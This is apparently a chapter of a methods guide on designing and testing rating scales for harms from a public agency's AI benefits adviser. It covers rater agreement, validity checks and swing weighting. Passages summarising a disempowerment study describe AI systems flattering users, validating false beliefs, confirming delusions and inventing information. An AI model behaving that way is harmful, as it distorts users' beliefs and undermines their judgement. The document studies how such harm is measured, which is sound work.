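Five levels, from 0 to 4, should be enough to separate three options and leave room for a higher score if an adviser turns out worse than expected. If the drafters can't say how a 2 differs from a 3 without using the word "more", they should merge the two. They also needn't fill every level. The Swiss leave the three lowest classes empty for violations of their territory because they record only damage that could lead to a significant violation.

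### Describing facts

Adjectives are easy to write as anchors but hard to apply. The Swiss scale for cultural heritage runs from damage to "individual" assets, through "several" and "many", to "very many", with a "serious" version of each. A curator with a dozen scorched paintings can't tell whether that is several or many. The order also implies that damage to several assets is worse than serious damage to one, even if that one is the country's greatest treasure.

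Even plain words can mean different things to different people. An American health survey asked how likely someone was to catch the AIDS virus from sharing plates, forks or glasses with a person who had AIDS. In 1989 Fischhoff asked a fairly similar group of people what they thought "sharing" meant. Of these, 82% pictured a single meal. But 39% assumed that it happened once, 20% several times and 28% routinely, while 12% were unsure. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public*, Treasury guidance from 2005 that recounts the experiment, adds that people were similarly uncertain about answers such as "very likely".

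On the agency's scale, the troublesome phrase is "good reason". One rater might accept "it's the official adviser" and another might not. The drafters should therefore list what counts. A claimant has a good reason to rely on an answer if they did at least one of these things:

- compared it with a letter, a cited source or the facts of their own case
- knew that the source had a good record on that kind of question, and knew nothing about their case that it was likely to have missed
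- had it confirmed by someone competent, such as a welfare lawyer

"It sounded sure of itself" doesn't count. The list lets claimants rely on experts, as the agency's definition of epistemic autonomy requires.

### Changing one thing at a time

When only one thing changes from level to level, raters have one question to answer. The Treasury's tool for assessing public concern about a risk has six indicators with five levels each, and its trust indicator changes more than one thing between levels. At level 1, people know and trust both the risk's manager and its creator. At level 2, they "don't know who manages the risk but trust 'whoever' does it". At level 3, they trust the manager but have some doubts about the creator. At level 4, they don't entirely trust either, and at level 5, they distrust both.

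The levels differ in whether people know who the manager is, whether they trust the manager, and whether they trust the creator. No level would fit claimants who trusted the company that built the adviser but not the agency that runs it. The scale also treats trust in "whoever" as a mild case. This is reasonable for measuring concern, since trusting people worry less, but at the benefits agency the same answer might mean that claimants trust too easily.

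When a harm has two dimensions and leaving one out would distort the scale, the drafters can give each dimension its own scale or combine them using a rule that readers can check, as the Dutch do. They shouldn't leave each rater to combine the dimensions privately.

### Adding cases and evidence

A short case at each level helps raters when the anchor's wording doesn't settle which level applies. Real cases are more convincing, but the agency has none for an adviser it hasn't launched, so it will have to invent some and replace them after a trial. Each case should fall clearly inside its level, because a borderline case would teach raters the exception before the rule.

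Each scale also needs a note of the evidence that places a case at each level. For trust, the UK government suggests that assessors find out, among other things, whether people think whoever manages the risk is competent, has a good record and acts in the public interest. Assessors then summarise the evidence beside the score and, if they can't agree, record the different positions. The benefits agency should adopt both practices, because critics can't check a score recorded without its evidence.

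### An illustrative scale for lost epistemic autonomy

The scale below is an illustration, and a real agency would have to test it. It covers only answers that could change a payment or a right, which excludes answers about opening hours. An interviewer goes through the last four covered answers that a claimant acted on during the year and asks why the claimant relied on each one.

| Level | Anchor | Invented case |
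|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claimant had a good reason to rely on all four answers | A carer doesn't understand the rule on savings, but a welfare lawyer confirms the answer. She compares the other three with her award letter. |
| 1 | The claimant had no good reason to rely on one of the four | A waiter checks three answers against his payslips. He accepts the fourth, on holiday pay, because it sounds official. |
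| 2 | The claimant had no good reason to rely on two or three of the four | A student compares an answer about rent with her lease, but acts on three others without checking anything. |
| 3 | The claimant had no good reason to rely on any of the four, and knew of nothing that contradicted them | A driver can say only that the adviser always replies at once. |
| 4 | The claimant had no good reason to rely on any of the four, and knew of something that contradicted at least one | A widow's letter gives her 30 days to appeal. The adviser tells her 60, and she waits. |

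Levels 0 to 3 differ only in the number of answers without a good reason. Level 4 adds a contradiction, so a claimant who ignores a contradictory letter once but has good reasons for the other three answers gets only a 1. A claimants' group might reasonably want a higher score for that, and the drafters should ask before they settle the wording.

The evidence for each claimant is the interview, the adviser's log or the notes of the staff member who answered, and any letters the claimant kept. Someone other than the interviewer assigns the level. Claimants who acted on fewer than four such answers don't get a score, so the agency should report how many claimants were left out. They may differ from the rest, for instance because they have given up asking.

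These levels describe one person's year, and the director has to compare options that affect thousands of people. The agency therefore needs a rule for breadth. On this illustrative rule, an option gets the highest level that at least 10 of every 100 scored claimants reach or exceed. Suppose a one-year trial in a few offices produces these figures:

| Option | Level 1 or higher | Level 2 or higher | Level 3 or higher | Level 4 | Option's level |
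|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: adviser answers everyone | 60 | 30 | 6 | 1 | **2** |
| B: adviser cites sources and refers to staff | 15 | 6 | 2 | 1 | **1** |
| C: staff only | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | **0** |

Option A gets a 2 because claimants receive a finished answer with nothing to compare it with. Some look for their letters anyway, or know that the adviser has been right about similar questions, and this keeps most of those claimants below level 2. Under option B, claimants can read the source or speak to staff. The option gets a 1 because a few treat the link to the source as proof and never open it.

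Under option C, the staff member usually has the claimant's file open and can admit being unsure, so most claimants have a good reason to accept the answer. Option C scores 0, but 8 claimants in 100 still took at least one answer without a good reason, so the score doesn't mean that nobody is worse off.

The threshold of 10 in 100 is a value judgement. If the agency used the typical claimant instead, option A would get a 1 and both B and C would get a 0, because more than half of the claimants under each are at level 0. A low threshold gives weight to a minority who lose a great deal. But any threshold can give similar options different scores, since an option with 9 claimants in 100 at level 3 would score lower than one with 11. The agency should publish the full row of figures along with the level.

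### An illustrative scale for lost warranted trust

The trust scale needs a different design, because it has to compare claimants' trust with the agency's record. The agency makes three promises that claimants might count on: its answers are right, it tells people when it has made a mistake, and it treats people in the same circumstances alike. These roughly follow Norris's competence, honesty and impartiality.

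Auditors check whether the agency keeps each promise in at least 90 of every 100 cases, and surveys ask claimants which promises they count on. A claimant's trust is misplaced if they count on a promise that the agency doesn't keep, or doubt one that it does. A promise is "affected" if at least 10 in 100 claimants misplace their trust in it in each of two surveys, six months apart. The second survey is meant to filter out brief reactions to a bad headline. The Dutch similarly give temporary unrest the lowest class or no score.

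| Level | Anchor | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No promise is affected | The agency keeps all three promises, and 95 in 100 claimants count on each. |
| 1 | One promise is affected, and fewer than half of claimants misplace their trust in it | After a newspaper story about one family, 20 in 100 claimants doubt answers that audits find reliable. |
| 2 | Two promises are affected, each by fewer than half of claimants; or one is affected by half or more | The agency hides its mistakes, and 70 in 100 claimants believe that it would tell them. |
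| 3 | All three are affected, each by fewer than half; or two are affected, at least one of them by half or more | A false rumour convinces 55 in 100 claimants that the agency favours one region, and 30 in 100 that it covers up mistakes. |
| 4 | All three are affected, at least one of them by half or more | The agency hides frequent errors that mostly hurt migrants, and most claimants count on all three promises. |

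This scale combines how many promises are misjudged with how many claimants misjudge them. Like the wetland scale from the nuclear-waste study, it sets trade-offs between the things it combines. For example, Level 2 counts one promise that most claimants misjudge as equally bad as two promises that a minority misjudge.

Suppose that under option A, auditors find 84 in 100 of the adviser's answers right, which is below the standard. Suppose also that 60 in 100 claimants rely on those answers because the adviser is quick and polite. This affects one promise and more than half of claimants, so the option gets a **2**. The other 40 claimants have good reason to doubt the answers, so they don't count as a loss.

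Option B gets a **1**. The adviser passes difficult questions to staff, and 93 in 100 answers are right, but 20 in 100 claimants doubt the answers, some because they take a referral as a sign that the adviser is incompetent.

Option C also gets a **2**, even though it involves no AI. Staff are right in 95 of 100 cases and treat people alike, but claimants wait weeks for a reply. Some conclude that such a slow office must also be careless, and 35 in 100 doubt its answers. Others suspect queue-jumping, and 25 in 100 doubt that the agency treats everyone the same. Fewer than half of claimants doubt each of these two promises.

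This scale doesn't count claimants' belief that the agency is slow, because it is correct. The director already measures the wait in days, so the scale includes only the mistaken conclusions that people draw from it. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid separates its criteria in a similar way. For example, it counts the cost of vandalism during unrest under costs, not under societal impact.

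Options A and C have the same level for opposite reasons. Claimants trust the adviser too much under A and the staff too little under C, so a more accurate adviser would help with A and a shorter queue would help with C. The agency should record whether trust is too high or too low next to the number. The director decides whether the two errors are equally bad when assigning values to the levels.

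The audit standard of 90 right answers in 100 can also change the result, because a drop from 91 to 89 means the believers are mistaken instead of the doubters. With 1,000 audited answers, the margin of error is about two points, so scores of 84, 93 and 95 are far enough from 90 that this error is unlikely to change the result. If a score is within about two points of 90, the agency should report both the level that applies above 90 and the one that applies below it.

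The two scales overlap a little, because a claimant who follows an unreliable adviser for no good reason adds to both. But one harm can occur without the other. Someone who checked the adviser's record last year, before an update made it worse, has a good reason for their trust even though it is now misplaced. The Treasury's tool has no total score, partly because its indicators aren't independent of one another. The director will eventually have to combine the two scales, so the drafters should write down the overlap now.

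### Common faults and repairs

Most bad anchors have one of a few faults. The drafts in this table are invented, but each could easily appear in a real scale.

| Fault | Draft | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| An adjective in place of a fact | "Serious loss of independent judgement" | The claimant had no good reason to rely on any of the last four answers |
| Likelihood mixed with severity | "Claimants will probably trust wrong answers" | Half or more of claimants count on answers that fail the audit; the forecast gives this a 70% chance |
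| A top level that is too extreme | "Citizens can no longer think for themselves" | The claimant acts on all four answers without a good reason, at least once against their own letter |
| A gap between levels | Level 1: under 10 in 100 misplace their trust. Level 2: half or more do | Level 0: under 10 in 100. Level 1: 10 to 49. Level 2: 50 or more |
| A response in place of a harm | "The minister needs a briefing" | Two promises are affected, each by fewer than half of claimants |

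Likelihood causes trouble because people naturally think of a bad outcome and its chances together. If level 3 means "moderate harm, probable" and level 4 means "severe harm, possible", a harm that is both severe and probable fits neither level. The UK government scores impact and likelihood separately. In its 2026 register, a national power cut and a pandemic from an unknown pathogen both have catastrophic impact, but the power cut has a low likelihood and the pandemic a 5–25% chance over five years. A planner needs to know both the impact and the likelihood, and a single combined score would hide one of them.

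When officials write scales for their own organisation, they can end up including responses to a harm alongside the harm itself. The top level for reputation in the New Zealand government's *Assess the impacts of risks happening* includes media interest that lasts for more than a week with major criticism of the minister or the organisation, which is a good observable fact. It also includes two responses, the need to brief the minister and the chief executive and the start of an external investigation. An investigation may be bad for an agency's reputation, but if it exposes a real fault, claimants can stop trusting unreliable answers, which would be an improvement on the benefits agency's scale.

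Gaps are easy to miss because drafters tend to picture typical cases. The Treasury's scale for control goes from voluntary risks that people fully control, to voluntary risks that they partly control, to risks that others impose on them. An airline passenger chose to fly but has no control over the plane, so this case fits none of the scale's levels. To find such cases, drafters can list every combination of facts that the anchors mention and try to place each one. On the autonomy scale, a claimant can have zero to four answers without a good reason, with or without a contradiction, and each possible combination belongs to exactly one level.

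## Testing whether the scale works

Every possible set of answers has a place on the autonomy scale, but two raters may still place the same claimant differently. If a claimant says she "had a look at the letter" before relying on an answer, one rater may accept this as comparing the answer with the letter, and another may not. The raters could also agree about every claimant and still be wrong, for example by giving high levels to people who had good reasons but explained them badly.

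The benefits agency therefore needs to test both reliability and construct validity. A scale is reliable if different raters give the same case the same level. Construct validity is how well a score reflects the concept its users say it measures, here reliance without a good reason. Reliability is easier to test because it needs only a second rater.

### Three measures of agreement

Exact agreement is the share of cases that two raters put at the same level. Agreement within one level also counts cases they put one level apart, such as a 2 and a 3. Weighted kappa compares the gaps between the raters' ratings with the gaps expected by chance.

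Suppose two raters score ten claimants from a varied group and ten from a group with few problems:

| Claimant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied group, rater 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Varied group, rater 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Mild group, rater 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mild group, rater 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

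Exact agreement is 60% in both groups. Agreement within one level is 90% in the varied group and 100% in the mild group, so on this measure the raters do better with the mild group. Kappa gives the opposite result. Its most common version squares each gap, so a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the raters ÷ average squared gap expected by chance)

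The gap expected by chance is the average of the 100 squared gaps between each of rater 1's ten scores and each of rater 2's. In the varied group the actual average is 0.7 and the chance average is 3.06, so kappa is 1 − 0.7/3.06, or 0.77. In the mild group the actual average is 0.4 and the chance average is 0.32, so kappa is −0.25. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative number means worse than chance. The mild group's low score is justified, because each rater found two claimants with a problem and they never picked the same one.

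The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a common set of labels for kappa: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. These labels are only a convention, and "substantial" agreement may not be enough if a claimant's level affects a close decision. Squaring the gaps between ratings treats the levels as equally spaced, but an ordinal scale only ranks them. The agency should publish the full table of levels each rater chose so that readers can see where they disagreed.

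### Grading 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale study of its kind, graded conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to disempower users. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about, or draft a public comment that misstates their view.

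Under this definition, neither deferring to someone nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. The benefits agency's definition is stricter about claimants who follow a correct answer without any reason to trust it. Such a claimant ends up with a true belief and perhaps the right payment, so Sharma and colleagues might find no disempowerment, but the agency would count the answer towards a higher level.

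Conversations seldom reveal what a user's values are, so the researchers mainly graded the potential for harm. They used three scales, shown here with shortened anchors:

| Level | Reality distortion potential | Value judgement distortion potential | Action distortion potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The AI gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings | The AI helps users clarify their own values | The user stays in control; the AI helps with goals or minor tasks |
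| Mild | The AI flatters the user or leaves small errors uncorrected | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values | The user asks for direction on minor decisions |
| Moderate | The AI validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The user regularly relies on the AI to judge right and wrong | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions |
| Severe | The AI confirms delusions or invents information | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

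The sample was 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those where the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded these on the three scales and on four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. Where the potential for harm was moderate or severe, the larger model also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret over a message the AI had written.

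Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three severe grades, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The model found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, but none of actual value judgement distortion.

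### What "within one level" leaves out

Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. On a four-level scale, four of the 16 possible pairs of ratings match and six are one level apart, so two raters choosing at random would be within one level of each other 62.5% of the time. A rater who marked every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human unless the human chose "severe".

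According to their appendix, Opus matched the human exactly on 260 of 350 ratings (74.29%), missed by one level on 77, and missed by more on 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human slightly more often, at 75.71%, but missed by two or more levels 34 times. Choosing Opus was reasonable, since large errors matter more. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) graded how thoroughly developers and outsiders report on AI systems. Its pairs of human annotators also agreed within one level about 96% of the time, but their exact agreement was higher, at 85.4%. That study also reported a statistic that, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, whereas Sharma and colleagues reported none.

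The 350 ratings came from only 50 conversations, each graded on all three scales and four factors, so the exact agreement for any one scale has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. One person supplied all the human ratings, so nobody can tell whether two people would agree with each other close to 74% of the time.

The test conversations were in English and came from users who had sent feedback. The researchers included extra conversations that an earlier classifier had graded severe. This was sensible, since a random 50 would probably have contained no severe cases, but it means the test can't measure how often the model wrongly grades an ordinary conversation as severe. The model graded about 76 of every 100,000 conversations as severe for reality distortion potential. If it wrongly graded one in every 2,500 ordinary conversations as severe, about 40 of those 76 would be false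 alarms, and a test on 50 conversations would almost certainly include none of them.

False alarms probably don't explain most of the severe cases. Summaries of those conversations describe disturbing exchanges, such as an AI repeatedly confirming that a user was the target of a coordinated surveillance plot. However, a language model wrote the summaries too, and the researchers noticed that some were not entirely faithful to the conversations.

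Screening caused errors in the other direction. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it removed about 12% of those the larger model would have graded moderate or severe on at least one scale or factor. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise and present their results as a broad picture, and the evidence supports using them that way.

### How often people disagree

A second human rater would probably have disagreed with the first fairly often. For the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two annotators classify each incident independently, colleagues review their work, and someone checks a random selection before publication. The database still includes a warning that mistakes happen. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced but did not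 eliminate variation between annotators, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experiences.

They found intangible harm especially difficult to annotate, because annotators often can't tell whether it happened or merely could have. One of the database's taxonomies deals with this by having annotators record whether each finding is known or only potential. The benefits agency's raters could add such a note for the claimant who "had a look at the letter".

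Raters agree even less when a scale relies on an adjective. In *Farsight* (2024), a study of a tool that helps developers foresee harms from AI applications, seven raters chose how strongly they agreed that "this harm is severe" for each of 895 possible harms. Their average weighted kappa was 0.09 for severity and 0.14 for likelihood, barely better than chance. *HarmPot* (2024), which presents a scheme for judging how much offline harm a social media post might cause, reports that its agreement score rose from 0.25 to 0.53 after revisions that merged overlapping categories, added others and clarified the instructions.

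The HarmPot researchers then held group discussions about the remaining disagreements and chose to publish each annotator's ratings separately rather than push for more agreement. This seems right when raters understand the anchors but hold different values. It wouldn't justify vague anchors, so the agency should ask raters to explain their disagreements before deciding whether these come from different values or unclear anchors.

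Raters also seem to agree less on severity than on the type of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 AI incidents involving children. On a random sample of 150, coders' agreement was acceptable for the category of harm but only moderate for whether an incident was a worst case. The study reports their agreement before they discussed their answers. Agreement after discussion would be higher, but it would not show how a lone rater performs.

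### Language models as raters

In 2025, Mylius estimated from spot-checks that the severity grades from the language model behind the MIT AI Incident Tracker differed from a human's by one or two levels in about 20% of incidents, more often in categories that depend on wording than in those with numbers.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's June 2026 pilot was more systematic but very small. The two experts each graded the severity of ten types of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was "fair", with a weighted kappa of 0.31. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus. Several of the eight language models tested agreed with this consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other.

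An agreement of 0.31 is a low standard for a model to meet. The comparison also favours the models, because a consensus has fewer careless errors than either expert's original grades and so is easier to match. Comparing each model with each expert's original grades would be fairer. The pilot probably also left out epistemic harm, which was not among the tracker's original ten categories.

The pilot also measured how often a model gave the same answer when it graded the same incident three times. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 94% and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 69%. A model at 69% is a poor choice of rater. But a high figure doesn't prove accuracy, since a model that graded every incident "negligible" would score 100%.

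The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the tracker's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to agreement between two experts, and promises an article on the subject. It says on the tracker's main page, *How is AI harming us?*, that a systematic validation study is not yet complete. Researchers are already using the grades as data. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* analyses 44,940 of them, so any consistent bias in the model could carry over into the paper's results.

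Other tests of language models as raters have produced mixed results. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a model's average kappa with people was 0.69 on injuries from autonomous vehicles, while people's average with one another was 0.56. The researchers call this a sanity check because they had only a few pairs of raters. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people judged whether users' messages to an AI were collaborative or directive, with a kappa of 0.506. A language model's kappa with their majority view was 0.395 for messages from a writing task and 0.199 for those from an image task. A model that works on one kind of case may therefore do much worse on another.

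*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception among AI systems, suggests one reason models and people disagree. The researchers read 48 disagreements and found that, for persuasion techniques, the model tended to follow the examples in its instructions while people followed the definitions, which were somewhat narrower. A model could also follow the benefits agency's invented cases instead of the definition. It might learn from the case of the student who checks her lease that only written evidence counts as a good reason, although the definition also accepts a source's good record.

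### Whether the score tracks the harm

To test construct validity, the agency can check whether the score changes with the things it should track and not with irrelevant ones. If the autonomy scale works, claimants at level 3 should accept more planted errors than claimants at level 0, and their levels should not depend on how polite or fluent they are in the interview.

Sharma and colleagues have evidence of the first kind. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential generally became more common as each amplifying factor became more severe. Among conversations with this potential, signs of actual harm also became more common as the factors became more severe, especially when users treated the AI as an authority or were attached to it. Disempowerment potential was also more common in conversations about relationships, where users' values matter more than they do in debugging code. One would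 expect these patterns if the scales measure what they should.

But one model graded the factors, the potential and the signs of harm from the same conversation. If it tends to give emotional language higher grades, all three grades will rise together whether or not anyone was harmed. Some anchors also overlap, so some of the correlation comes from their wording. For example, a user who keeps asking the AI what to do may get a higher grade both for action distortion potential and for treating the AI as an authority. Attached users may also have longer conversations, which give them more chances to mention regret.

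In the forum discussion *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a reader asked how strongly the three scales and four factors correlate with one another. If dependence and action distortion potential nearly always rose together, for example, they might be measuring the same thing. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), a proposal for studying emotional conversations with AI over time, treats reliance and autonomy as separate concepts because a person can rely heavily on something and still control their choices. The benefits agency therefore should not give a claimant a higher level just for asking the adviser 50 questions a year.

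A rater can agree closely with a human and still measure the wrong thing, so testing a scale requires reading the flagged conversations as well as measuring agreement. The authority factor had some of the highest exact agreement between the model and the human. Yet when the researchers grouped the conversations flagged for this factor, the second most common pattern was users making the AI call them "Master" or act as their servant, the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. A test on 50 conversations had not revealed this.

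Satisfaction would be a poor check on validity, because users gave the flagged conversations a higher share of positive ratings than average.

### What single conversations can't show

Sharma and colleagues could see that someone had asked an AI to write a message, but usually not whether they sent it. They found signs of actual harm only when users mentioned it in the same conversation. This missed anyone who sent the message and regretted it but never came back to say so, and anyone who never realised that a belief was false. They therefore think the rates of actual harm they reported are probably too low.

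Because they examined each conversation in isolation, they also could not tell one person who handed over 50 decisions from 50 people who handed over one each. The benefits agency scores each claimant over a year because this difference matters.

Li and colleagues separate what a system does, how people use it and what happens to them, and warn that a measure of one can't replace a measure of another. The reality distortion scale mostly grades what the AI says, while the other two scales mostly grade what users ask it to do. None of the three scales measures what happened to the user. Li and colleagues also describe a four-week study of chatbot use in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes, but people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Because participants chose how much to use it, the extra use may have been a result of their problems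 instead of a cause.

Longer experiments can separate these explanations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a study that randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none at all. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, and everyone answered surveys before and after. The group without an AI serves as the baseline, as option C does for the benefits agency. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, several effects that a single session would have missed emerged over repeated sessions, including a growing sense of closeness to the AI and more disclosure of personal information. Even three weeks is a short time for a loss of judgement to develop, and *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) notes that cumulative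 effects in everyday life remain unclear.

Interviews can fill some of the gaps in transcripts, but people may misremember what they did. *RealCompanion* (2026) examines messages between ten people and their AI companions. The companion started the exchange on 217 of 430 days, and users sent one of its suggested replies only 33 times in 12,795 messages. Interviews might not have revealed either pattern. The agency should compare what each claimant says with the adviser's log and the claimant's letters.

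### A minimum test plan for the agency

Small rating errors can change an option's level. In the invented trial, 6 of every 100 claimants under option B were at level 2 or higher, below the threshold of 10, so option B got a 1. Suppose raters recognise 90% of those claimants but also put 5% of everyone else at level 2 or higher. For every 100 claimants, they would place 5.4 there correctly and 4.7 wrongly, a total of 10.1. Option B would then rise to level 2, the same as option A.

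The agency can start testing before it launches an adviser, by using invented files and interviewing claimants who have dealt with staff. It should repeat the tests during the trial, because reasons for trusting an adviser may be harder to judge than reasons for trusting a person. The numbers below are illustrative, and the agency should set its own before it sees any results.

| Test | What the agency does | What counts as failure |
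|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | Two trained raters independently score 100 files spread over all five levels | Weighted kappa below 0.6, or any two neighbouring levels that raters often confuse |
| Errors at the threshold | The raters also score 200 randomly chosen files, and a panel sets a reference level for each | More than 2 in 100 claimants below level 2 get a 2 or higher |
| Repeat interviews | A second interviewer speaks to 40 claimants within two weeks about the same four answers | The two interviews often lead to different levels |
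| Changed facts | Raters score 20 pairs of files that differ in one detail | Adding a lawyer's confirmation of an unsupported answer makes no difference, or poorer English raises the level |
| Planted errors | Volunteers who already have a level take the planted-error test | Those at levels 3 and 4 accept no more catchable errors than those at level 0 |

The files for the agreement test need to cover every level, or the raters could agree often by giving almost everyone a 0. The random files show how the scale works on the real mix of claimants. The panel for the random files might include a welfare lawyer and someone chosen by a claimants' group.

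The panel should review every file, including those on which the raters agree. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) compared a classifier with a human annotator, then re-examined only the items they disagreed on. Kappa rose from 0.713 to 0.936. The paper notes that kappa could only have risen, because nobody rechecked the items on which the two agreed but might both have been wrong.

Repeat interviews matter because if the interviewer makes a mistake, it affects both raters who read the notes. The changed-facts test is the easiest check of validity, since the agency knows in advance which details should matter. For example, a claimant who checked an answer but struggles to explain it in official English should get the same level as a fluent claimant who also checked.

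Raters should not know which option a claimant used, since someone who dislikes the adviser might score option A more harshly. Staff can replace "the adviser" and officials' names with "the source" in every file. After scoring, the agency can ask raters to guess which option each claimant used. If they guess much better than chance, the files still reveal the option, and the agency should check whether the guesses affected the scores.

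If the agency uses a language model as a rater, it should finalize the instructions before testing the model, and test it on files that nobody used in writing them. It should compare the model with each human rater separately and have people check a random sample of the claimants the model scored 0. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) records, for each study it reviews, who supplied the human labels, whether the researchers reported agreement, and how they resolved disagreements. The agency should publish the same details.

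The trust scale needs different tests because its levels follow from counts. Two auditors should check the same 200 answers to see whether they agree on which are right. Interviewers should ask roughly 20 claimants what they think the survey questions mean. For example, a claimant who says the agency "treats people alike" may mean only that everyone has to wait.

When a scale fails a test, the drafters should revise the anchors and test the scale again on new files, because raters will remember the old ones. If they can't get raters to distinguish two levels, they should merge them. If raters still disagree despite good anchors, the agency can use each rater's scores separately to calculate each option's level. If the order of the options depends on which rater's scores are used, the director has no sound basis for preferring one option to another on this objective.

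## Turning levels into values and weighing them against benefits

If the scales pass these tests, the director can set each option's levels beside the main benefit of an AI adviser, which is speed. The agency measures speed by the share of claims it settles within ten days, because claimants who get quick answers send in complete forms sooner. The trial gives these results:

| Option | Lost autonomy | Lost warranted trust | Claims settled within ten days |
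|---|---|---|---|
| A: adviser answers everyone | Level 2 | Level 2 | 90% |
| B: adviser cites sources and refers to staff | Level 1 | Level 1 | 70% |
| C: staff only | Level 0 | Level 2 | 60% |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one, in which case the director can drop the dominated option. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a British government manual, notes that this is rare in practice. None of the options here dominates another, since A is the fastest, B does best on trust and C does best on autonomy. The director therefore has to decide how much speed a level of each harm is worth.

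### From levels to values

A value function usually gives the best level a 1 and the worst a 0. The director has to place the levels in between so that equal gaps in value represent equally large losses. The quickest method is direct rating, in which the director picks a number for each level and then checks the gaps. If a drop from one level to the next lowers the value by 0.4 and another drop lowers it by 0.2, the first should seem twice as bad to the director.

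*On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) describes another method, bisection. The decision maker finds the point at which half of the improvement from worst to best has happened, gives it a value of 0.5, and then splits each half in the same way. This is easy with percentages, because the decision maker can name any point. A constructed scale has only a few levels, so the decision maker has to compare the improvements from one level to another instead.

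Suppose the director thinks the fall from level 0 to level 2 on the autonomy scale is as bad as the fall from level 2 to level 4. Level 2 then has a value of 0.5. The director sees one unsupported answer in four as a lapse and two or three as a habit, and judges the fall from level 1 to level 2 to be four times as bad as the fall from level 0 to level 1. This puts level 1 at 0.9. If the fall from level 2 to level 3 is one and a half times as bad as the last one, level 3 gets 0.2. The same questions about trust produce the second column:

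| Level | Value for autonomy | Value for trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

On these values, falling to level 3 on autonomy is eight times as bad as falling to level 1. When answering, the director should picture a whole option rather than a single claimant. The trust column gives the same value to trusting too much and trusting too little. A director who thinks one is worse can give them separate values.

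### Why "how important is autonomy?" gives bad weights

The director still can't add the columns, because a full point on one scale may matter more than a full point on another. Each scale needs a weight, which should depend on how far the options differ on it. For this reason, *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (Parnell and Trainor, 2009) calls it an inadequately defined question to ask how important each objective is. Someone may think price is very important when buying a car, but if the prices of all the cars on the shortlist are within £200 of each other, price should hardly affect the choice.

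Swing weighting includes that range in the question. The analyst asks the director to imagine an option at level 4 on both harms that settles 60% of claims within ten days, and then to choose which one of the three to move to its best point. Suppose the director picks autonomy. That swing gets 100 points, and the director judges the swing in trust and the swing in speed, from 60% to 90%, to be worth 75 points each. Dividing by the total of 250 gives weights of 0.4 for autonomy and 0.3 each for trust and speed.

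If a scale's range changes, the weights must change too. Suppose the analyst shortens the two harm scales to run only from the worst to the best level the three options reach. The autonomy scale then covers half of its old swing and the trust scale three-tenths, so the points become 50, 22.5 and 75, and the weights become 0.34, 0.15 and 0.51. The director cares about autonomy as much as before, and the options keep their order under the new weights. But an analyst who took the old autonomy weight of 0.4 as a measure of importance, and used the old weights on the shortened scales, would move option A from second place to last.

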